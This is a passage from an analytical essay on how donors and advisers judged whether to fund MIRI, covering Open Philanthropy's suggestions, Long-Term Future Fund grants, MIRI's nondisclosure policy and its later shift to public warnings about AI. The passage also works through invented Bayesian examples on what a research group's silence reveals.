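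Cotton-Barratt accepted the distinction but suspected that MIRI explained its work too little or in the wrong way. He thought its researchers sometimes tried to persuade readers that their approach was correct instead of helping readers see where it might not apply. He wanted the researchers to separate the reasons for studying a mathematical model from the theorems about it, so that readers could judge each on its own. If an assumption rested on a "slightly incoherent intuition", he wanted them to write that down.

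Another commenter had been to a MIRI workshop on decision theory and promised to write up one of the ideas discussed there. The commenter could describe the idea fairly easily at a party but got completely lost trying to write it down, and concluded that much of what MIRI knew was folklore. This suggests that people who knew MIRI's researchers had evidence that people who only read the papers lacked. That evidence is risky, though, because a conversation at a party rarely exposes the misunderstandings that Cotton-Barratt said researchers often discover when they write an idea out carefully.

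Cotton-Barratt gave to MIRI in 2016 partly because he expected its communication to keep improving. *Embedded Agency*, published in 2018, was much the sort of explanation he had asked for. But MIRI announced nondisclosure by default in the same season, and a donor who had followed his reasoning would have had to reconsider whether to expect further improvement.

### The suggestions from Open Philanthropy's staff

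Every year from 2015 to 2019, Open Philanthropy published a list of charities that members of its staff suggested to individual donors. The staff described them as reasonably strong options within a cause, not as the best places to give. They explained their suggestions briefly and didn't expect to persuade anyone who didn't already trust the person making the suggestion. They also left out charities whose whole funding gap Open Philanthropy intended to cover, so a charity could be missing from a list even if the staff thought highly of it.

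Open Philanthropy's first list, published in December 2015, included no AI safety organisations. Nick Beckstead suggested a charity that campaigns on nuclear weapons, but mentioned that Open Philanthropy gave AI risk a higher priority. MIRI's absence that year therefore does not imply a rejection.

Two people named MIRI in Open Philanthropy's 2016 donation suggestions. Daniel Dewey, who worked on its AI grants, gave his reasons in order of importance. First, MIRI was ready to use more money on AI risk, and he knew of very few organisations that were. Second, it was unusually pessimistic about catastrophic accidents, and he thought the field needed some people who concentrated on how standard approaches could go wrong. Third, Open Philanthropy might have underrated MIRI's research, in which case donations could be very valuable because conventional funders were unlikely to support that kind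 of work.

Dewey also repeated his employer's strong reservations about the research, so his suggestion was close to a bet that the assessment he was quoting might be wrong. He praised MIRI for concentrating on what it considered most effective, though he disagreed with that judgement. These views are consistent, but they give a donor little reason to think that the next paper will be good.

Dewey and Larks, writing in the same month, both favoured donating to MIRI, but they disagreed about some of its staff moving towards machine learning. Dewey thought the move might improve MIRI's research, while Larks worried that it was a mistake.

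Dewey also warned donors not to treat the size of Open Philanthropy's grant as decisive. Open Philanthropy's staff had thought they could defend any amount from zero to $1.5 million a year. They chose $500,000 largely because it seemed to convey their mixed opinion accurately, so the sum was a poor guide to how much money MIRI could use well.

Beckstead's reasoning was mostly the same as Dewey's, but he gave the comparison that Larks had found missing from Cotton-Barratt's account. For donors interested in AI risk, he ranked MIRI first and FHI, his former employer, second. He saw a larger funding gap at MIRI, which could have hired at least two promising researchers on trial if it had had the money. Like Cotton-Barratt, he mainly compared what an extra dollar would do at each organisation, and said little about whose research was better.

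Beckstead also relied on Christiano and Carl Shulman, a researcher whose judgement on AI risk he trusted a great deal. Both had told him that Open Philanthropy's grant should have been larger. He noted that both had connections to MIRI, and that other people he trusted were very unenthusiastic about its work. He still gave the favourable opinions substantial weight because he wanted donors to support a range of approaches.

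Another of his reasons was that his views on AI risk had been moving towards Eliezer Yudkowsky's, and he thought they might move further. He saw extra money for MIRI as a suitable response to changes of mind he could already anticipate. This makes sense if he expected new evidence to support Yudkowsky's views, because he then had reason to adjust his opinion at once. But people also drift towards the views of those they talk to most, and expecting that kind of drift isn't a reason to donate.

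The 2017 suggestions from Open Philanthropy were less favourable to MIRI relative to other organisations. Dewey still included it, but only referred readers to the previous year's arguments and Open Philanthropy's latest grant, while giving new reasons for FHI and CHAI. Beckstead now had no real preference between MIRI and FHI. He was more impressed than before by both organisations' records, including their ability to attract talented people, but no longer saw much difference in how much they needed money. In the meantime, Open Philanthropy had made its much larger grant to MIRI. The case he and Cotton-Barratt had made in 2016 depended heavily on a shortage of funds, so donors couldn't simply rely on it a year later.

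Open Philanthropy's 2018 suggestions had no section on AI, and nobody named MIRI, FHI or CHAI. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI before he joined Open Philanthropy, had commented on Cotton-Barratt's post that he too had donated to MIRI in 2016, for strikingly similar reasons. In 2018 he wrote that several of the best opportunities he had seen in earlier years now had less room for more funding, partly because of Open Philanthropy's own grants. He preferred small one-off gifts to people he knew well, the Effective Altruism Funds (which include the Long-Term Future Fund), and a donor lottery.

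In a donor lottery, people pool their money and one of them wins the right to decide where all of it goes. Someone who puts $1,000 into a pool of $100,000 has a 1% chance of directing the full amount. They still direct $1,000 on average, but they only need to study the charities if they win, when the larger sum makes weeks of research worthwhile. This suited a field in which most small donors didn't have time to evaluate a group like MIRI.

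Muehlhauser's stated reason for not discussing MIRI was financial and applied to several organisations. His silence is easy to misread because Soares announced MIRI's policy of nondisclosure by default in the same season, but Muehlhauser didn't mention the policy. Larks's refusal that December did not have a financial explanation.

In 2019, when its policy was about a year old, MIRI returned to Open Philanthropy's list. Claire Zabel, writing for a committee that handled Open Philanthropy's grants to several organisations whose work was hard to assess, suggested 80,000 Hours (a career advice charity), CEA and FHI to donors who cared about the long-term future. She added that MIRI and Ought were "fairly compelling" too, but only for people who found the case for reducing AI risk plausible and thought these groups' specific approaches were worth supporting.

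Because of that last condition, the suggestion told donors little if they were unsure about MIRI's approach, and those who already thought it was worth supporting hardly needed the suggestion. Zabel also explained that the committee didn't want to provide all the funding for these organisations, partly because other donors were fairly well placed to evaluate them. She didn't mention that nondisclosure had made MIRI much harder to evaluate.

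### Giving through intermediaries

Some donors supported MIRI indirectly. In 2015 Michael Dickens, who published a long account of how he decided where to donate, concluded that Raising for Effective Giving looked like the strongest charity. He thought its work with poker players raised much more than it cost, and he liked that the money went to groups including MIRI and Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities.

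Suppose, with invented figures, that each dollar given to Raising for Effective Giving leads players to donate four dollars, one of which goes to MIRI. MIRI then receives as much as it would from a direct gift, and other charities share three dollars. The advantage shrinks if the players would have donated anyway. Dickens's choice was favourable to MIRI, but it also let him avoid relying entirely on MIRI's research, because much of the money would go to other causes.

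The Long-Term Future Fund gave much more. According to EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018), Beckstead, who was still managing the fund, awarded MIRI $488,994 that August, a little over half of the roughly $917,000 the fund paid out in the round. The rest went to 80,000 Hours, CEA and the Center for Applied Rationality.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *July 2018* (2018) explained that Beckstead had chosen organisations committed to both effective altruism and the long-term future. He hoped they would use the money to save their employees' time or make them more productive, though they were free to spend it on something else. He set the amounts roughly in proportion to the number of staff, with some extra for MIRI because donors had shown more interest in the Long-Term Future Fund than in the other fund he was distributing. The grant shows that Beckstead considered MIRI's employees worth supporting,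 but his reasons had little to do with recent research. The grant's size mostly reflects how many employees MIRI had and how much money he had available.

Beckstead made this grant about three months before MIRI announced its new policy of nondisclosure by default, so it can't be a judgement on that policy. The fund made its next payment on 30 November 2018, eight days after the announcement, following a short application process. EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018) reported that four recipients received a total of $95,500. That was less than a fifth of what MIRI alone received in August.

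By the following spring the fund worked quite differently. Its managers chose among applications through independent votes and discussion, according to EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), and awarded $875,150 to 21 recipients, an average of about $42,000. In August they gave $415,697 to thirteen recipients, an average of about $32,000. Donors could no longer assume that half of the fund's money would go to MIRI. They got much fuller explanations than Beckstead had provided, but these had their own bias because, as EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019) acknowledged, the manager most excited about a grant usually wrote the case for it.

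### What the advisers relied on

| Adviser | Position on MIRI | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt, 2016 | Donated for the first time | Conversations with its researchers, some of its papers, and its need for money |
| Dewey, 2016 | Suggested it, along with FHI | Open Philanthropy's assessment, and the chance that it was too harsh |
| Beckstead, 2016 | Preferred it to FHI | Dewey's reasons, the opinions of people he trusted, and its need for money |
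| Beckstead, 2017 | Ranked it level with FHI | Both groups' records, and a smaller difference in need |
| Muehlhauser, 2018 | Didn't mention it | Less room for funding at several organisations he had favoured |
| Zabel's committee, 2019 | Suggested it to donors who liked its approach | Not explained in detail |

Larks relied on papers far more than any of these advisers did. Open Philanthropy's reviewers also read papers closely, and in 2016 they formed the lowest opinion of MIRI's research. Most favourable verdicts that year came from people who gave more weight to MIRI's need for money, the character of its staff, or the value of having someone work on neglected questions. *Logical Induction* complicates this pattern, since it impressed both Larks and the reviewer behind the 2017 grant.

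In its December 2016 fundraising appeal, MIRI listed evaluations by Dewey, Beckstead and Cotton-Barratt among its external endorsements. The three were much less independent than they looked, because Dewey was summarising Open Philanthropy's assessment, Beckstead mostly agreed with Dewey, and Cotton-Barratt had written partly in reply to the same assessment. If Open Philanthropy had misjudged how ready MIRI was to use more money, at least two of the three endorsements would have been wrong for the same reason.

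Cotton-Barratt's and Beckstead's arguments also both depended on MIRI being short of funds, which was changing as donors read them. MIRI had raised $589,248 from 251 donors towards a target of $750,000. By 22 December, further donations had covered the shortfall of about $160,000, though MIRI still described itself as fairly short of money for hiring. The argument remained reasonable, but it became slightly weaker with each donation.

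The advisers had also influenced one another. Dickens thanked Beckstead and Dewey for their help with his 2015 account. In 2017 Dewey was giving his own long-term-future donations to Beckstead's fund because he trusted Beckstead's judgement. Larks had worried that year about the field depending so much on one person, and Dewey's choice suggests this was a real problem. A donor who consulted Dewey, Beckstead and the Long-Term Future Fund would have been relying mostly on Beckstead's judgement.

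Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant was the verdict most likely to be independent, because it drew on the opinion of an expert who had examined *Logical Induction*. But outsiders couldn't tell how independent it was. A commenter on Cotton-Barratt's post asked Open Philanthropy how it had evaluated MIRI, and learned that Open Philanthropy didn't have permission to share the reviewer's identity or reasoning. The commenter thought a panel of experts should have made the decision, and complained that MIRI had published nothing in a journal or a prestigious AI conference since 2015. The complaint about publications was too strong, since a prestigious AI conference had accepted the grain-of-truth paper in 2016. The argument for a panel is harder to dismiss, because one anonymous person's opinion had carried so much weight.

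Even donors who read all these verdicts would have seen a flattering selection of opinions about MIRI. Beckstead warned in 2016 that people unenthusiastic about MIRI would probably be less vocal in public than its supporters. For example, ten well-informed people might split evenly on MIRI. If four of the five supporters publish their opinions but only one of the five sceptics does, donors will see four recommendations and one criticism, and may conclude that informed opinion strongly favours MIRI.

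## Should donors fund research they cannot read?

In the 2018 review, Larks described a dilemma about secret research. Donors who fund it because the researchers say it is important "risk being taken advantage of by charlatans", but refusing to fund it gives researchers a financial reason to reveal information hazards, meaning true information that could cause harm if it spread. For example, a theory that makes AI safer might also help someone build a dangerous system.

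Larks thought MIRI was in a situation that might call for extreme secrecy. Without it, careful researchers might avoid risky subjects, much as people in business have stopped putting sensitive information in emails. If saving the world required secret research, someone would have to do it, and Larks wasn't sure anyone would do it much better than MIRI. But Larks didn't think donors could fund people just for claiming to do good.

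One small donor's refusal probably puts very little pressure on an organisation to publish. MIRI (2018) opened a fundraiser four days after announcing its policy and raised $946,981 from 345 donors, about a fifth of what it expected to spend in 2019. It passed its first target of $500,000 but missed its second of $1.2 million. MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reports that the next year's fundraiser raised $601,120, including matching funds, from more than 250 donors, less than a tenth of its planned budget for 2020. The secrecy may have contributed to the fall, but the two totals may not treat matching funds the same way, and donations vary for many other reasons.

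In either year, one person's decision to give elsewhere would hardly have tempted MIRI to release something dangerous. The pressure to publish grows if hundreds of donors follow the same rule, or if the donor is as large as Open Philanthropy, which in 2017 had planned to provide about half of MIRI's budget. But a donor that large can also ask to read the work in private.

### Do MIRI's reasons apply to donors?

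Most of the reasons MIRI gave for withholding results were reasons to withhold them from the public. Soares offered them to explain what he believed and didn't expect them to persuade every reasonable person. A donor also has to ask whether these reasons justify withholding results from the people who pay for the research.

The most serious reason was that MIRI's results might be dangerous. MIRI sought what it called deconfusion, which Soares described as being able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. He didn't know whether its results would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each rounded number with a lower and an upper limit. A computer might record one third as lying between 0.333 and 0.334, so three times that number lies between 0.999 and 1.002. This shows how large the rounding error could be, but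 it doesn't make any calculation faster. If MIRI's results were like that, Soares thought MIRI should share them as widely as possible.

Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but the people who developed modern machine learning relied on it heavily. If MIRI's results were similarly useful, they might help other researchers build powerful AI long before anyone could make it safe. Soares thought it was very hard to predict what a new idea would lead to, so he favoured caution and delay. He added that the danger mattered less if advanced AI was close, because new theory would then have little time to change how people built it.

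This is a good reason not to publish. It is also a good reason not to show the work to small donors as a group, because research shared with 345 strangers is hardly secret. But it doesn't rule out showing the work to one careful reader whom donors trust, and Soares wanted to keep the option of sharing results with selected groups.

Another reason was that secrecy helped MIRI's researchers think. Soares reported that many of them flinched away from new ideas whose possible dangers they hadn't yet considered. MIRI had tried "closed" retreats, where everyone knew the discussion would stay private, and researchers said they could think more freely there. The new policy let them share an idea with colleagues first and worry about its safety only before releasing it more widely. The evidence for this benefit was the researchers' own impressions, including Soares's, and he didn't compare their results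 with and without secrecy.

The MIRI employee Bensinger (2018) linked to the announcement on LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions*. The top-rated comment there, by Ben Pace, who helped to run the site, was about focus. Pace quoted a tweet that described the internet as both a superb education and a perfect opening for marketers. Soares considered focus a minor benefit, and compared MIRI to start-ups whose founders say they concentrate better when they work in secret and don't take money from outside investors.

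That comparison suggests funders can distract researchers too. Researchers who know a donor will read their notes may start choosing ideas that are easy to defend. But a donor who reads only finished results, perhaps a year later, would interfere much less with a closed retreat.

Soares also wanted to save time, because MIRI was in a hurry and explaining early ideas is slow. He compared such ideas to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who recorded his intuitions about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Soares thought most people could wait for MIRI's equivalent of those equations. This reason applies almost as much to donors, who also need an explanation, but a few days with one expert would probably take much less time than writing papers for everyone.

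Finally, Soares argued that outsiders would lose little by waiting, because machine learning researchers weren't using logical induction or MIRI's decision theory anyway. That doesn't justify withholding results from donors, who want them as evidence that the research is going well. It is also a little at odds with the fear that results could be dangerous, because a result that nobody can use is unlikely to help anyone build a dangerous AI soon. Soares replied that an idea might lead to a dangerous one five or ten years later. That makes the two reasons consistent, but MIRI could still have released some results after checking them, as it had done with *Logical Induction*.

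### What silence might mean

Larks listed several other explanations for a research group's silence. Its staff might be slacking off, might have failed to produce anything publishable, or might be hiding something bad they were doing. They might also have discovered that "it is fun to fool ourselves into thinking we have exciting secrets".

In 2019 Larks added that MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent, which suggested that they at least believed their work was important. But Larks also thought that many talented, reclusive teams in history had spent years on pointless projects.

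Sincere self-deception is the hardest of these explanations for a donor to rule out, because researchers who honestly overrate their own secrets will give the same assurances as those who are right. In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter who had spent much of their career around people trying to keep secrets called the AI risk community's view of secrecy "profoundly unrealistic" and sometimes romanticised. This is a reason to take seriously the possibility that MIRI was fooling itself, though it doesn't show that it was.

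### How much a silent year shows

An invented example shows how secrecy changes what a donor can learn. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 60% chance that a research group is productive. If the group publishes openly, the chance of a year without a major paper is 20% if it is productive and 80% if it isn't. After such a year, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the group is productive:

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.44 ≈ 27%

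Now suppose the group has announced that it will keep most results secret. A productive group will probably publish nothing major, so the chance of a silent year is 90% if it is productive and 95% if it isn't:

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.54 / 0.92 ≈ 59%

The donor has learned hardly anything. If the chance of a paper is the same each year, then after three years without one, the probability that the group is productive would be about 2% for the open group but still 56% for the secret one. The secret group could publish nothing for seven years before the donor thought it was probably unproductive. A secret group's silence is therefore only weak evidence of failure. MIRI's lack of papers in 2018 was not a good reason to think its research had failed, but its secrecy policy also removed the test that could have revealed a failure.

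That test helps even a donor who starts out optimistic. Suppose a yearly donation does 10 units of good if the group is productive and none if it isn't, while another charity reliably does 5. A donor who is 60% confident that the group is productive should choose it, because 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the group publishes openly, the donor can keep giving after a year with a major paper and switch after a year without one. There is a 56% chance of a major paper, which would raise the donor's confidence to about 86%. The second donation is then worth about 0.56 × 8.6 + 0.44 × 5 = 7 units on average. If the group keeps its research secret, a year without papers gives the donor no reason to switch, and the second donation is still worth 6.

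With these figures, secrecy reduces the good the donor can expect to do in the second year by one unit. The donor should accept that loss if secrecy makes a productive group's work at least a sixth more valuable, since 0.6 × 11.7 is about 7. Soares expected a "significant net speed-up" from the policy, so a gain of that size isn't absurd, but the donor can't check whether it has happened.

The example also assumes that productive and unproductive groups are equally likely to choose secrecy. If 10% of productive groups and 20% of unproductive ones would choose it, the decision to go private would lower the donor's estimate that the group is productive from 60% to 43%. The drop should probably be smaller for MIRI. As Pace noted in a comment on the 2019 review, MIRI had been cautious about publishing even when it had real results, and had reportedly spent almost six months deciding whether to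 release its work on logical induction.

### Ways to trust work that outsiders can't read

Larks considered several ways a donor might still trust a secretive organisation. The most promising was for major donors to be insiders who could read the secret work and tell smaller donors whether it was worth supporting. Larks knew of no such arrangement at MIRI, and joked that if one existed, not having heard of it was perhaps reassuring about MIRI's ability to keep secrets.

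Governments often pay for secret research. In a later LessWrong discussion, a commenter pointed out that people who work for military contractors routinely need background checks and a specific reason to know something before anyone can tell them. A government can send its own cleared experts to inspect the work it pays for, but small donors to MIRI had nobody to do this for them.

The reader would need to understand the research, be fairly independent of MIRI, and be willing to say publicly that it was disappointing. In the invented example, suppose the reader approves of 80% of productive groups and 30% of unproductive ones. After a silent year, approval would raise the donor's estimate from 59% to about 79%, and a refusal to approve would lower it to 29%. One imperfect reader could give the donor back most of the information lost to secrecy. But if the reader is a friend of the organisation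 who approves of 95% of productive groups and 85% of unproductive ones, approval would raise the estimate to only about 61%.

A suitable reader for MIRI's research would have been hard to find, and even an independent expert could have read all of it and still been unsure of its value. People who already knew the work well were often MIRI's friends, and Open Philanthropy's reviewers had struggled to see the point of some of its published definitions. Soares admitted that most outsiders would probably consider the new research of academic interest only, and that the case for it rested mainly on abstract arguments.

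Larks also suggested that donors could rely on researchers who were "impeccably deontologically moral", meaning they would follow rules such as not deceiving people even when breaking them seemed likely to do more good. Researchers who believe their work might save humanity, and who judge their actions only by the consequences, could think it justified to mislead a few donors to keep the work going.

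Larks didn't think MIRI met this standard, but didn't explain why. Larks thought the same about many other organisations. This remedy would only work if donors knew the researchers well, and it wouldn't protect them from researchers who were honest but wrong about their own progress. Larks's 2019 review covered the problem more briefly, and this was the only remedy it still mentioned.

In 2018 Larks had also wondered whether donors could hope that MIRI's employees would leak evidence of wrongdoing without leaking anything dangerous. Employees would have to notice a problem, risk their jobs and friendships, and describe the problem without revealing the research. Such leaks might expose fraud, but they are much less likely to reveal that a project is making no progress, because its staff may not know that yet and few people would consider slow research a scandal.

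Donors could also rely on MIRI's past record. Soares cited its contributions to decision theory, logical induction and reflective oracles, and said the new research was closely related to the old. That record justified a fairly high initial estimate of MIRI's chances, but donors couldn't use it to judge whether the new work was succeeding. MIRI was also hiring more engineers and relying more on software experiments, so its earlier mathematics became weaker evidence each year.

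Donors who paid only after results appeared, as Larks planned to do with individual researchers, would avoid the risk of paying for nothing. But someone else has to cover salaries in the meantime, and a secretive organisation may not release its best results for years, if ever. This method also brings back the original dilemma, because researchers would earn more by publishing, even when they shouldn't. It works best for results that are safe to share but not yet written up. Soares's solution to the tiling agents problem was an obvious candidate, since MIRI already intended to publish it.

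### The exchange under the 2019 review

Pace, who had endorsed donating to MIRI for several years and still did, replied at length to Larks on LessWrong. He had mixed feelings about the secrecy but wasn't worried that MIRI would abuse it. He had never relied on its technical papers, most of which had confused him. He trusted its leaders to think clearly because he found their worldview coherent and because they had recognised early that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

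Pace also thought that MIRI's secrecy had removed little outside scrutiny, because there had never been much. Academia and industry had mostly ignored MIRI's work. A few people on LessWrong had engaged with it, including Christiano, Armstrong and Wei Dai, and Pace was sorry that they could no longer do so. But Christiano and Dai had already said that they didn't see why MIRI's approach would work. Pace doubted that they would have made a much more damaging criticism unless they could prove that the approach failed, which he thought unlikely.

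Another commenter replied that Open Philanthropy had checked the work and that *Logical Induction* had led to its grant. Pace agreed and said this was one reason he wanted MIRI to write up a few clear results over the next few years. Open Philanthropy's support had not been a major factor in his own view of MIRI.

This was a significant concession, because most outsiders had ignored MIRI's papers, yet a public result had changed the mind of its largest institutional supporter. A commenter also linked to an essay in which Dewey estimated a roughly 10% chance that MIRI's theoretical work would be very helpful. Sceptics could assess the research MIRI had published, and their verdicts differed.

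Larks gave little weight to MIRI's admission of slow progress in 2019, but Pace found it more believable than a glowing report. He admitted that MIRI might be "playing one level higher", using modesty to win trust, but he mostly believed that its staff cared about saying what was literally true.

Pace also worried that without such reports he might spend about five years making plans that depended on MIRI, only to learn that its researchers had long been realising their work was doomed. MIRI's yearly accounts and few published results were some of his main evidence of how the research was going.

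A candid report should raise a donor's trust in MIRI's next report more than it raises their confidence in the research. If MIRI admitted slow progress in 2019, donors could more easily believe a claim of rapid progress in 2020. But even a truthful report can't show whether the researchers were right about which results counted as progress.

A researcher whose work MIRI funded objected on different grounds. They agreed that it was fair to judge organisations only by their public output, but not that a policy of secrecy should immediately disqualify one. They compared secret research to a charity's administrative costs, which donors would prefer to be low but which don't stop them from judging what the charity achieves overall. For example, a group that spends half of its $1 million budget on secret work that turns out to be worthless could still be a better choice than an open group with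 the same budget, if its public work is better than everything the open group produces.

Judging a partly secret organisation by its public work alone is sensible, and it would have allowed Larks to give MIRI full credit for papers like *Risks from Learned Optimization*. But it also means comparing all of MIRI's large budget with only part of its work. Larks assessed that year's public papers but didn't say whether they alone would have justified a donation.

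The same researcher handled dangerous ideas differently from the way Soares described. They didn't pursue research they expected to increase risk, and most of what they kept private was at an early stage. Soares feared that researchers who worked this way would avoid some of the most important ideas. Both views may be right for different kinds of work, but donors could judge only the kind whose results were made public.

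### Was MIRI wrong, or did donors lack grounds?

Larks declined to donate to MIRI despite thinking its secrecy might be necessary. Larks also worried that hiding the best work would make the field look unproductive and put off new researchers. Pace found it funny that Larks could suspect MIRI of having no good research and then complain that it was hiding some of the field's best. The two worries are consistent for someone who doesn't know whether the hidden research is good, since donors may be wasting their money on it or the field may be missing out on useful work.

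Pace's position was almost the reverse of Larks's. He thought the secrecy was quite bad for public discussion of AI risk at the time, but he still endorsed donating. He trusted MIRI because he had followed its thinking for years, and he couldn't easily pass that trust on to a donor who hadn't. Soares accepted that MIRI would lose donations because of the policy, and he didn't claim that donors owed MIRI their trust.

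A donor can be right to fund a group despite a lack of evidence. In the invented example, the secret group remained slightly better than the alternative after a silent year, since 0.59 × 10 is more than 5. If the alternative had been worth 6.5 units, the donor should have chosen it from the start. A donor considering MIRI therefore also had to consider how good the organisations with readable research were. Larks's high opinion of CHAI made refusing MIRI easier to justify.

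But Larks's objection to giving "in good faith" was stricter than a comparison of expected results, and seems to have been partly about the example such donations would set. If donors regularly paid for secret work on trust, unproductive groups would have more reason to claim secret work too. A rule against these donations would discourage this, but would sometimes deny money to a group whose secret research was good.

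## How do the verdicts look after what became known later?

The secret research that donors had to take on trust in 2018 turned out badly, by MIRI's own account. *2020 Updates and Strategy*, which MIRI published on 21 December 2020, quotes Soares as saying that the project he was most excited about had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

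### What MIRI disclosed about the failure

Soares said the project had tried to find practical new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent. He wasn't sure whether it failed because MIRI had carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard, or because the underlying theory was wrong. He also thought the project was moving too slowly. If human-level AI might arrive soon, a sound but slow project could be worth abandoning for a faster one. Soares and many others at MIRI still had some hope for the theory.

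A donor would draw different lessons from these explanations. Poor execution would be a reason to doubt how MIRI ran its projects, and a flawed theory would be a reason to doubt its researchers' judgement, which supporters like Pace had relied on. If the problem was simply very hard, the failure is little reason to doubt MIRI. Donors couldn't tell which explanation was right, because Soares didn't describe what the researchers had built or where it went wrong. MIRI's next strategy update, three years later, repeated his verdict without adding technical details. Other researchers therefore can't easily learn from the failure.

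Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved to new experiments. Most of the work in MIRI's other research programmes was also undisclosed, and MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of the rest. So donors learned how the largest programme had gone but little about the others. Agent foundations research continued.

The announcement did settle the argument over MIRI's 2019 report of slow progress. Larks had given the report little weight, but the reader who had found it informative was right. It gave donors who took it seriously a year's warning before the project ended.

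### The 2020 and 2021 reviews

Larks published the 2020 review shortly before MIRI's announcement and added a note about it on 25 December, so the announcement did not influence the decision not to donate to MIRI that year. In the encoded text, Larks wrote that MIRI seemed to have good people and a good record, and that the little it released was strong. But Larks couldn't support a large organisation that had gone many years without tangible evidence. Larks chose CHAI, the Long-Term Future Fund and probably the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI).

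Larks discussed three pieces of MIRI's public work in that review, all online posts. One, by Hubinger, compared eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. Another, Garrabrant's *Cartesian Frames*, lets researchers divide the same situation into agent and environment in different ways. For example, they could treat a football team as one agent, or a single player as the agent and the rest of the team as part of the environment.

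In the 2021 review, Larks reported that most of MIRI's engineers had left and wrote that the failure of its secret programme "does not significantly change my opinion of them". That is consistent with how little credit Larks had given it, but it ignores that MIRI's leaders had chosen the programme over everything else they could have worked on. Its failure was at least a small reason to trust their next choice less.

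Larks also called Garrabrant's paper on finite factored sets excellent. It offers a new way to work out which events could have influenced others without first drawing a diagram of causes. But MIRI now had about $30 million in cash and pledges, mainly because of large cryptocurrency donations. That was enough for roughly five years of spending, far more than the eighteen months Larks considered reasonable, so even a donor who didn't mind the secrecy had little reason to give.

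Larks's only planned donation in 2021 was to the Long-Term Future Fund, even though the same review criticised the fund for making anonymous grants and for leaving about $3.5 million of payments off its website total. Larks donated anyway because what the fund had shared privately was adequate. In 2018 Larks had suggested that insiders might read MIRI's secret work and vouch for it, and was now doing something similar for the fund. Readers had less reason than before to rely on Larks's assurance, because Larks had by then acquired many conflicts of interest that couldn't be listed individually, and told readers to assume a conflict with any organisation in the review.

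### Criticisms, and the end of the series

A commenter on the 2021 review asked why neither it nor the 2020 edition had covered infra-Bayesianism, a framework by Kosoy and Alex Appel. The framework is meant for agents whose list of possibilities leaves out the truth, such as a program that predicts traffic using only models that don't account for roadworks. MIRI had named infra-Bayesianism and *Cartesian Frames* as its most interesting public work of 2020.

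Larks replied that the work did seem to be affiliated with MIRI and that a review might follow if time allowed. MIRI published so little that leaving out one of its two favourite results removed a large part of the evidence. A similar omission would have mattered less for CHAI, which produced so many papers that Larks could only sample them.

Alex Flint, who wrote about AI alignment, made a more general criticism in his reflections on the 2020 review. He admired Larks for weighing the papers instead of counting them. But he thought the conclusions depended on recognising "depth", meaning how much research improves people's understanding of how to build beneficial AI, and he didn't know how anyone could recognise it quickly. Even years later, he found it very hard to say which work from 2012 or 2018 had moved the field forward.

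Flint also rejected Larks's theory of how the field would succeed. Larks believed that solving interesting problems would attract more researchers, who would then solve more problems. Flint compared this to adding programmers to a large software project, where the growing mess makes careful work harder. A commenter replied that researchers can ignore other people's papers, and mentioned someone at MIRI who mostly did. Flint clarified that he was happy to help individuals who wanted to contribute, but worried about using prestige to draw people in.

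If Flint was right, a small group working quietly on hard problems might be worth more than its list of papers suggested. This could have helped MIRI's case, but it gave donors no way to tell whether a group's work was deep or merely slow.

The 2021 review appears to have been the last, though a reader later asked for a 2022 edition. Larks wrote in the 2021 review that collecting information was taking up time that used to go into analysis, and asked for a research assistant for the following year.

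### From research to public warnings

Meanwhile, MIRI changed what it asked donors to fund. According to Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), it spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, supporting research on a smaller scale, and arguing with others in the field. In 2023 it adopted three objectives: an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, public communication, and research. Bourgon, who had become chief executive, expected research to be a lower priority than the other two.

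MIRI had changed direction before. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming it would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided that assumption was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. It later concentrated on building a community, then on agent foundations from 2013, and then on the projects that failed. A donor in 2016 was funding one phase of an organisation that changed its plans every few years.

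The latest change had two causes. MIRI had become more doubtful that anyone would solve alignment in time. In autumn 2023, a poll of most of its researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until human-level AI. MIRI had also become more hopeful about politics, because the public and officials responded better than it expected to arguments about extinction. Bourgon pointed to an article by Yudkowsky in *TIME*, public warnings by the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and a US Senate forum at which the majority leader asked participants how likely they thought doomsday was. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called communication and policy change its new top priority.

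A dissenting note attached to the update argued that research was still MIRI's main advantage in the longer term. Its writer wanted MIRI to produce technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards, and expected persuading AI companies and scientists to achieve more than regulation in the next one to three years. A reader of the update predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would put people off technical research. Others congratulated MIRI for admitting that its old plan wasn't working.

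By the end of 2025, MIRI had a communications team of about seven people and a governance team that wrote papers, briefed officials and drafted an international agreement (MIRI, 2025). It still supported a small amount of technical alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue that building superintelligent AI with anything like current methods would kill everyone. For 2026, MIRI planned to produce less new material and do more to help other people raising the alarm. It has since launched AI StopWatch, which it describes as an experiment in AI news and analysis, and compiled a memo of Chinese statements about international cooperation on AI.

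### What donors have to judge now

Most of MIRI's effort now went into outreach, which Larks had largely left out of the reviews, partly because it was hard to assess.

MIRI's book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and interviews with its authors received millions of views. These figures measure how far the message spread, not whether it changed any decision. MIRI also reported that several members of Congress, whom it didn't name, had said the book affected their thinking. That is closer to what a donor wants to know, but it is MIRI's own account. MIRI thought it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence, and wanted to hire someone to measure which arguments worked.

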